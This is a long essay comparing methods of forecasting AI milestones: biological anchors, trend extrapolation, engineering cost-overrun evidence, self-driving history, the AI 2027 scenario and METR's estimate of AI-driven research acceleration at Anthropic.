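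Erdil's point about a missing algorithm is also the most common objection to affordability forecasts. A developer with enough compute still needs researchers, experiments and a way for the system to attempt the task a huge number of times. Karnofsky accepts that this could be prohibitively difficult. He replies that a forecast spanning decades is too early only if researchers can't find the missing ideas in that time, and that progress attracts more money and talent to the search.

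A second reply is that compute helps researchers find methods. Epoch AI points out that researchers proposed many of deep learning's successful algorithms decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive. On this account, the method still arrives some unknown time after the compute. Moravec's threshold was passed at least two decades ago, so the delay can be long.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, expected an earlier date than Cotra's because he thought AI methods would change too much for any steady rate of algorithmic progress to capture. Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) covers his case against Cotra. In a February 2026 follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander found that no such change had occurred. He counted two bends in the trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and another around 2024, when developers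 began letting models compute for longer on each problem. Cotra's forecast already took the first into account, and Alexander did not think the second was a big enough break to be what Yudkowsky had predicted. He concluded that Yudkowsky had been right to expect an earlier date, but that the existing approach, rather than a new one, had brought it forward.

### Whether the requirement is too uncertain to use

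*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky objected that the brain was the wrong guide altogether. As Alexander summarizes the objection, an AI system has to use some particular algorithm, and nobody has a reason to expect its efficiency to be close to nature's. Scientists designing programs is so different from worms competing to survive that the compute needed for one is a poor guide to the compute needed for the other.

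Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026) relays a more specific problem from reader David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated how far AI lagged behind the brain partly from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But Cotra's model starts counting algorithmic progress in 2020. It halves the compute requirement every two to three years, so moving the start by 20 years changes the requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

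The usual defence is that the date depends only on the logarithm of the requirement. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except a human-scale brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's result, because the extreme anchors cancel out. Karnofsky defends the method as a way to set limits on the date in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The upper limit is also open to dispute, since *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* argues that Cotra may have vastly underestimated the computation in evolution.

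More recent forecasters largely base their compute requirements on measurements of AI instead of estimates from the brain. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate coding, derives its requirement from METR's time horizons. This gives the requirement an empirical basis, but it also makes the forecast depend on the performance trends that the cost method was supposed to avoid.

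### Which of Cotra's inputs proved wrong

Small differences in the trends moved Cotra's result by decades. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept her model and compute requirement but took the trends from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. This moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* attributes much of the gap to different assumptions about how quickly compute prices halve. The superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run by 2025 to cost $35 million, while Cotra assumed $1 billion. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost $61 million.

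Cotra's trends were closer to the truth, but one was very inaccurate. *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (Crox, 2025) used Epoch AI's measurements to check Davidson's model, which shared several of Cotra's assumptions. The table compares Cotra's inputs with the figures Crox used.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold a year | 1.35- to 1.6-fold a year |
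| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion by 2025, then 1.4-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year | 3-fold a year |

Alexander considers Cotra's forecasts for spending and hardware impressively close and blames her estimate of algorithmic progress for most of the error. Cotra had written that she spent less time on that estimate than on any other main input. Her chief source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative system than on a narrow, well-defined test.

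Both steps made the forecast later. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to gain, while methods at the frontier were improving much faster. Even for image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, and Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor is $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, 300 billion times as much. According to Crox, effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's model, while Alexander puts the figure for Cotra and Davidson at 3.6-fold. Starting from 2020, the gap would take roughly 21 to 29 years to close at those rates, and roughly 11 years at the 10.7-fold growth that Alexander reports for the actual trend.

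Alexander concludes that correcting the growth rates would have made the forecast look prescient, and says that Davidson's model gives 2030 with the new numbers. Crox's breakdown attributes less of the change to the growth rates. Correcting them moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the compute requirement from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, based on an estimate that AI systems could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks, moved the date to 2032 on its own. Both changes together gave late 2028. Crox's final scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. So the requirement matters more than its defenders suggest, especially when growth is slow. A 5,000-fold error shifts the date by about nine years at 2.5-fold annual growth and by three and a half at 12-fold.

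The corrected rate for algorithms is also open to question. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that "algorithmic progress" usually includes better training data, so the name is misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) adds up the known improvements to the algorithms themselves and finds that many are small. One popular design, which uses only part of the network at a time, gave a twofold or threefold gain, while five other techniques together gave less than a 1.5-fold gain. If much of the threefold annual gain comes from data, a forecaster needs a separate reason to expect that gain to last.

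A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less charitable explanation for the late date, which was that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance. If Cotra had used a faster rate for algorithms, the commenter argued, some other input would have changed to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had very little evidence to choose from, because hardly anyone had measured algorithmic progress by 2020. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision shortened the forecast through about five changes, none of them a simple increase in the algorithmic rate, and that Cotra attributed the revision mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to new events. This shows that a reasonable person could have got a much earlier date from the same model in 2020, though it does not show bias.

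## The case that the last part takes longest

Forecasts based on doubling and those based on cost both assume that the remaining work resembles the work already done. Sceptics think this is often false, because people solve the easy part first and then treat it as a fair sample of the whole.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised this objection in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He found that AI projects tended to go through "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, a program he had helped write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

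Machine translation also stalled after quick early progress. Researchers built a mechanical dictionary in 1954, and many of them thought a working translator was close. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million trying to get one, without success. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard.

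Bar-Hillel also coined the term "first-step fallacy", according to Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Dreyfus used it for the belief that AI research moves along a continuum with human-level AI at the end, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. If the monkey's altitude record doubled several times, the doubling formula would give a date for the moon landing, even though the monkey could climb no higher than the top of the tree.

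Dreyfus was right to doubt the predicted dates but wrong about what computers could eventually do. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Dreyfus thought digital computers could never translate ordinary language, but in 2021 Mitchell listed translation among the tasks that had proved relatively easy for machines. His comparison of AI with alchemy allows for this outcome, since he notes that people did eventually turn lead into gold, after they had given up alchemy and learned nuclear physics. Modern translation programs learn from examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote, which is a comparable change of method. The first-step objection is therefore a good reason to doubt a date based on early successes, but it can't be used to predict a different date, because nobody knows when a better method will appear.

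### Milestones that recede

*The AI Progress Paradox*, written in 2023 by the software developer Steve Newman, makes the related argument that people can see the full size of some problems only after solving part of them. This argument does not rely on any fixed limit to what computers can do. Engineers need a car that stays in its lane before they can learn how it handles windblown rubbish, and it must handle rubbish before it can drive enough miles to come across a fire crew. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would put traffic cones on driverless cars to confuse them. Similarly, cancer researchers discovered that they were dealing with many different diseases by developing drugs that worked for some patients and not others.

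Reaching a milestone can also reveal that it was not the one that mattered. People assumed that a computer would need general intelligence to play chess well, until programs did it by searching through possible moves. Newman thinks GPT-4's success on an advanced school biology exam similarly showed that the exam required less reasoning than almost anyone would have said five years earlier.

The doubling formula gives a later date if the estimated requirement keeps rising. Suppose a system must improve a hundredfold and its ability doubles every year, but researchers' estimate of the ability required doubles every two years. The gap then shrinks by half a doubling a year, so reaching the goal takes 13.3 years instead of 6.6. If the estimate grows as fast as the ability, the gap never shrinks.

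Newman expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area, to take decades. He observed that the tasks AI was mastering in 2023 took a qualified person a few minutes and needed no knowledge of a particular workplace. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours. These are still self-contained test tasks, however, rather than ordinary work.

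This makes Newman's argument hard to test, because once a system passes a milestone, a critic can always say it was the wrong one. The only way to prevent this is to write down beforehand which milestones would count as a test.

### Rare cases and the march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave one reason the last part of development is slow in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He calls it a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, while a product may need three (99.9%) or more. In his experience, each extra nine takes the same amount of work as the one before.

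If each nine also takes the same amount of time, the error rate is falling exponentially. If it halves every year, each nine takes 3.3 years:

| Success rate | Failures | Years after reaching 90% | Percentage points gained since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 0 | |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.09 |

The success rate seems to stall at 99%, even though the system is improving as fast as before. A forecaster who plotted the log-odds of success would see an almost straight line and would not expect an early finish. On that scale, going from 90% to 99.99% is slightly further than going from 1% to 90%. So progress can be exponential and the last part can still take a long time. The disagreement is often about how reliable a system has to be.

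Whether the last part takes longest depends on how much harm a failure does and how many steps must go right in a row. If a job has 1,000 steps and each works 99.9% of the time, the job succeeds 37% of the time. For 99% of such jobs to succeed, each step must work 99.999% of the time. Much lower reliability is enough when people can take over the difficult cases. Karpathy, for example, expects call centres to give AI about 80% of the work and leave the rest to staff.

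The assumption that each nine takes equal work may be too optimistic when failures have many rare causes. Suppose the second most common cause produces a quarter as many failures as the most common one, the third a ninth as many, and so on. Engineers who fix the causes in that order must fix 6 to remove 90% of failures, 61 to remove 99%, and 608 to remove 99.9%. Each nine takes about ten times as many fixes as the last. Rare causes are also harder to find, because after each nine, test cars must drive ten times as far to encounter the same number of failures. The work per nine can stay constant only if engineers become much faster or find fixes that deal with many causes at once.

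### What early cost data predict in engineering

Engineering programmes provide a large body of evidence on how well early results predict final ones. Many use earned value management, whose forerunner the US Department of Defense introduced in 1967. Its main measure is the cost performance index (CPI):

$$\text{CPI} = \frac{\text{budgeted cost of the finished work}}{\text{actual cost of the finished work}}$$

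Suppose a contract has a budget of $100 million. The contractor has spent $25 million and finished work budgeted at $20 million, so the contract is 20% complete and its CPI is 0.80. If the rest goes equally badly, the final cost will be $100 million ÷ 0.80, or $125 million. To stay within budget, the contractor would have to do the remaining $80 million of work for $75 million, which means working a third more efficiently than before.

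That rarely happens. *Cost Performance Index Stability* (Christensen and Heise, 1993) examined 155 defence contracts and found that in 134 of them the cost performance index (CPI) varied by less than 0.2 between 20% complete and the end. The CPI usually drifted downwards, so the paper recommended treating a cost forecast based on it as a minimum. Christensen's *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts* cites a government review of more than 500 contracts that found that a contractor who was over budget at 15% complete was highly unlikely to recover.

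The US Navy's A-12 bomber was 48% complete when an analyst calculated its CPI as 0.76. Finishing on budget would have required an efficiency of 1.22 on the remaining work. The officer in charge treated the CPI forecast as the most the aircraft could cost. The government cancelled the contract in January 1991.

The CPI is stable partly because it is cumulative. If the contract in the example reaches the halfway point with a CPI of 0.80, and the next tenth of the work has a CPI of 0.60, the cumulative CPI falls only to 0.76. Christensen and Heise acknowledge this effect. When they calculated the CPI separately for each three-month period, it was stable after the halfway point in only 10 of the 155 contracts.

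Later researchers disputed how general the finding was. Petter, Ritschel and White (2015), in *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts*, got a similar result from 209 newer contracts when they used the original definition of stability: 83% were stable from 20% complete. But a forecaster needs to know whether the early CPI is close to the final one, and from 20% complete it stayed within 0.10 of its final value in only 56% of the contracts. The share that passed this test didn't reach 80% until the contracts were 55% complete, or 75% complete for a similar index of schedule performance.

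Even these figures may be too optimistic, because Petter and colleagues left out 165 contracts whose budgets changed partway through, which probably included many of the worst overruns. They also describe a 2008 study of 45 construction and computing projects outside the defence sector, where the index often settled only after 80% of the work was complete. Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyzing stability* that cost forecasts for long defence development programmes settled at around 70%.

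Early cost data therefore tend to show that a programme is in trouble but understate how much. The understatement is usually moderate, at least in the defence contracts. A CPI that slips from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the final cost from 111% of the budget to 125%. The genome was a far more extreme case, because its last 8% took 19 years.

Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher who studies large projects, has collected data from many more industries. His overview *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that nine out of ten very large projects cost more than planned, and that overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. The Channel Tunnel went over budget by 80% and the Sydney Opera House by 1,400%. According to The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023), his database of over 16,000 projects shows that 8.5% met their original estimates for both cost and time, and only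 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. His co-author Dan Gardner says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that a little under half stayed within budget, so most of those must have been late.

Flyvbjerg's figures compare results with plans, and promoters have an incentive to make plans look cheap. The figures show that forecasters should distrust an official schedule, but are weaker evidence against extrapolating from a programme's measured output.

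### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of AI looking almost finished for a long time. Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Driverless vehicles did well in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. Karpathy had a faultless ride around Palo Alto in one of its cars in about 2014, and thought a product was very close.

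Many forecasters expected self-driving cars to arrive in 2020. Mitchell quotes a 2015 Guardian headline that told readers they would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and a 2016 Business Insider forecast of 10 million self-driving cars by then. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million of them within a year. None of this had happened when Mitchell wrote in 2021. By 2023 many companies had given up, and Newman reported that a driverless car from Cruise, a rival of Waymo, had driven into wet concrete and stopped there.

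Then paid driverless service grew quickly. The table combines figures from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, Human Progress' *Waymo has doubled its weekly paid robotaxi trips since May* and the forecasting company FutureSearch.

| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 months |
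| April 2025 | 250,000 | 6 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" | unknown |

By September 2026 the service was open in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month, Waymo (2026) reported 270 million miles of autonomous driving and estimated that its cars had prevented 841 crashes that would have injured someone, or about one for every 320,000 miles.

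Counting nines would have given a better forecast than the headlines did. Patel says human drivers make a mistake about once every 400,000 miles. If the car Karpathy rode in around 2014 needed help once every 100 miles, which is only a guess, it had to become 4,000 times more reliable to match them, a gain of 3.6 nines. Karpathy thinks Tesla gained two or three nines in five years. At that pace, the car would have matched human drivers between 2020 and 2023. Those dates are too late for millions of self-driving cars by 2020, but they are consistent with a service that was growing in 2024.

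Whether self-driving has arrived depends on how the milestone is defined. In October 2025 Karpathy said it was still nowhere near done, because Waymo had few cars, ran them at high cost and relied on remote staff. His milestone is self-driving on such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence.

### Whether better tools shorten the last part

Defenders of steady doubling respond to the record of overruns by arguing that projects run late when builders use much the same tools throughout, and that delays are less common when the tools improve during the work. The Human Genome Project supports their argument, since sequencing became much cheaper during the project and the work finished two years early.

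Size and repetition explain the differences in cost overruns among power plants at least as well as improving equipment does. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late* (2018) describes a study of 401 electricity projects, only 39 of which had no cost overrun. Dams and nuclear reactors had the largest and most frequent overruns, while solar and wind farms, whose equipment has improved rapidly, seemed the least risky. But the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) found that roads, bridges and mines also have lower cost overruns than dams. The tools used to build them have not improved as solar panels have. A solar farm consists of many identical panels, so a crew can use what it learned from installing the first thousand when it installs the next thousand.

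The reply explains computing projects less well. Computers improved enormously over the decades these records cover, yet Flyvbjerg lists an overrun of 400–700% for the British health service's IT system. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget* reports that 18% of IT projects go over budget by more than half, and that these projects overrun by 447% on average. Faster computers do little to help a project whose main difficulty is working out what the software should do.

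Self-driving also had rapidly improving tools. Deep learning transformed computer vision during the 2010s. Without it, self-driving cars might not have arrived at all, but they still came years later than predicted. Better tools help most when they remove whatever is slowing the work, as long-read sequencing machines did for the genome's repetitive stretches.

The defence contracts suggest that repetition matters too. Petter and colleagues found that the CPI was steadier in production contracts, where a manufacturer makes more copies of an existing design, than in development contracts, where engineers create something new. Most AI milestones are more like development work than production work.

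Patel replied that self-driving engineers spent much of their time building basic perception and common sense, which general-purpose models now provide from the start. Putting AI to work in a new field might therefore be more like bringing a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because he thought the models still had many gaps, but he agreed that software should spread much faster than cars.

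Waymo took eight months to go from its first rides in San Antonio to serving everyone in the city, which gives some idea of how long a new city takes. It began offering rides there in February 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. It later paused the service because of how its cars performed around floodwater, as KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports. After software updates, Waymo resumed rides in September and opened the service to everyone in the city in October.

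## The case that AI will speed up its own progress

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend assume that whatever drives it will keep working at the same pace. In AI, this could lead them to predict milestones too late, because AI systems now write code, run experiments and analyse results for the companies that build them. If that help brings the next systems sooner, and those systems help even more, future progress will be faster than past progress.

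### Shrinking doubling times

Suppose an ability takes 4 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 3.6 months, then 3.24, and so on. If the first doubling takes $d$ and each later one takes $q$ times as long as its predecessor, then $n$ doublings take

$$d \times \frac{1 - q^n}{1 - q}$$

With $d = 4$ and $q = 0.9$, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. As $n$ grows, $q^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $4 \div 0.1$, or 40 months, but never reaches it, however many doublings the milestone requires.

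| Doublings | Total increase | Months if every doubling takes 4 | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8-fold | 12 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 20 | 16.4 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 40 | 26.1 |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 80 | 35.1 |
| 30 | about 1 billion-fold | 120 | 38.3 |

Nothing can double infinitely many times in 40 months, so the curve has to break down at some point. Until then, the distance to the milestone matters even less than it does with steady doubling. Needing twenty doublings instead of ten adds nine months, compared with 40 months under steady doubling. How quickly the doubling time shrinks matters a great deal, because the upper limit on the total time is 80 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last and 27 months if each is 15% shorter.

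That rate is very hard to estimate from early data. After one year, the accelerating curve has risen 10.4-fold. A plain exponential with a doubling time of 3.5 months reaches the same level in that time, and the two curves are never more than 11% apart during the year. The scatter between individual AI systems would hide a gap that small. But the plain exponential takes 35 months to double ten times, nine months longer than the accelerating curve.

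A total's growth rate can also rise while each of its parts grows at a constant rate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. If both companies kept growing at these rates, combined growth would level off near tenfold a year.

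The pace of AI progress may also have changed only once. Epoch AI fitted seven kinds of curve to data on AI capabilities. Some assume steady progress, some assume one shift when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and others assume continuing acceleration. A one-time shift and continuing acceleration can both fit past data, but only continuing acceleration implies that the next doubling will take less time than the last.

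### AI 2027 and the AI Futures model

The best-known forecast based on this idea is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027, as each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

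The *AI 2027* scenario was faster than some of its authors expected. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the project's timelines model gave December 2028. After OpenAI released GPT-5, one of the authors agreed in a forum discussion started by tdko that progress seemed slower than in the scenario, but added that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model's central accelerating path, which led to March 2027. Such curves are difficult to use in practice because a new system can disappoint and still leave the early date plausible.

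In December 2025 the project released a new model, the AI Futures Model. Its main milestones are:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

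The model includes a feedback loop. As effective compute grows, AI systems can do a larger share of coding and better judge which research to pursue. This makes algorithms improve faster, which raises effective compute again. The share of coding that AI can do follows an S-curve, so the speed-up grows roughly exponentially at first and accelerates near full automation.

The first version used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. It is hard to decide which time horizon to require, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. In August 2026 they therefore gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

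An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. In the simplest version of the method,

$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1}\right) = 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives spring 2028. The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is late 2027. With a current uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as something like a lower bound, it is spring 2030.

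Uplift is hard to measure well enough to choose between these dates. METR (2026) recruited 57 software developers for a study of how much AI sped up their work, but the results missed some of the developers and tasks that probably benefited most. Asking developers to estimate their own speedup does not solve the problem, because METR had already found that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

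*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 in December 2025 to mid-2028 by April 2026. He had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the required time horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, lowering the required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

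The August update moved the dates only slightly. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI development. Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, published five days earlier.

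The group also compares events with the original scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to 75%. The August update put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures included and the averaging method. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

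That is a good record for such a specific scenario, but it does not yet test the central claim. Most of the acceleration in *AI 2027* comes after AI automates coding, so steady progress up to that point could produce a similar score. Some other predictions were further off, including that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026 and that the public would pay much more attention to AI. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's records of real research work show slower growth than the scenario predicted.

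### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the first detailed outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up research inside a leading AI company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

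The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and figures on how much code employees produced. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

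METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues infer from these estimates that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts the AI speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. When they graded the scenario in August, the other measures were still behind it.

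AI was still mainly assisting human researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible explanation for that lower figure is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was a third faster than METR measured, the same recent gains would amount to an acceleration of only 1.4.

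Estimates of the acceleration also depend on whether they include unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had earlier estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that progress in the public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos, a larger family of models, without a lasting change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

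In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. The remaining models fitted quite well with a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be a substantial acceleration, but a forecaster who treated the jump as part of the trend would overestimate how fast progress will continue.

METR thinks its estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. But the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so gains in less clearly defined work may be smaller.

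Outsiders cannot check most of the argument. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including much of the analysis of what could slow progress. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help other developers go faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% attributed to AI therefore depends largely on METR's judgement, although public evidence supports the 1.9 figure.

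### How much faster researchers must be working

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed.

Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms, and only algorithmic progress has sped up. To double the total growth in effective compute on a log scale, algorithms must now improve three times as fast as before if they used to contribute half of that growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to contribute two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three because METR's estimates are uncertain.

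Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

$$\text{research output} = \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

If compute for experiments follows its earlier trend, raising research output to two to three times its level requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes each researcher about ten times as fast.

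Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that those using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, so the similarity between the figures is less meaningful than it looks.

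Code output suggests a lower minimum. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with the analysis.

A tenfold speed-up is surprisingly large compared with earlier estimates. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI sped up research engineering by a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 a few months later. A rise from 1.6 to 10 in roughly half a year would mean that uplift minus 1 doubled about every month and a half, more than three times as fast as Kokotajlo assumed in August. Engineering is only part of research, so the figures are not fully comparable. Still, either the earlier estimate was much too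 low, the newest models were an exceptional improvement, or Cotra's calculation overstates the uplift.

### Bottlenecks to automated research

The main objection is that AI can multiply researchers but not the chips on which they run experiments. In Cotra's formula, a hundred times as much labour always gives ten times as much research. A more general formula, which economists call a constant-elasticity production function, allows a shortage of compute to set a limit:

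$$\text{research output} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $L$ is labour, $K$ is experiment compute, and $\rho$ describes how easily one can replace the other. Cobb–Douglas is the case where $\rho$ approaches zero. If $K$ is fixed, unlimited labour makes research at most 32 times as fast when $\rho$ is $-0.2$, 5.7 times as fast when it is $-0.4$, and twice as fast when it is $-1$.

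METR's findings count against the lowest of these limits. If AI has made Anthropic's algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast with no extra growth in experiment compute, a limit of 2 is too low. A limit of 5.7 would still be consistent with the findings, and it would stop the acceleration long before progress got close to the vertical part of the shrinking-doublings curve.

Tom Davidson, whose earlier model simulated AI's effect on its own development, and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought have since answered the objection. They argue that estimates of $\rho$ from ordinary industries are a poor guide to research done by vastly more and better minds. Automated researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop failed ones early and learn more from small ones. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments. Davidson accepts that compute could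 become a serious constraint later in the process. These replies make a low limit less likely, but they do not establish how high the limit is.

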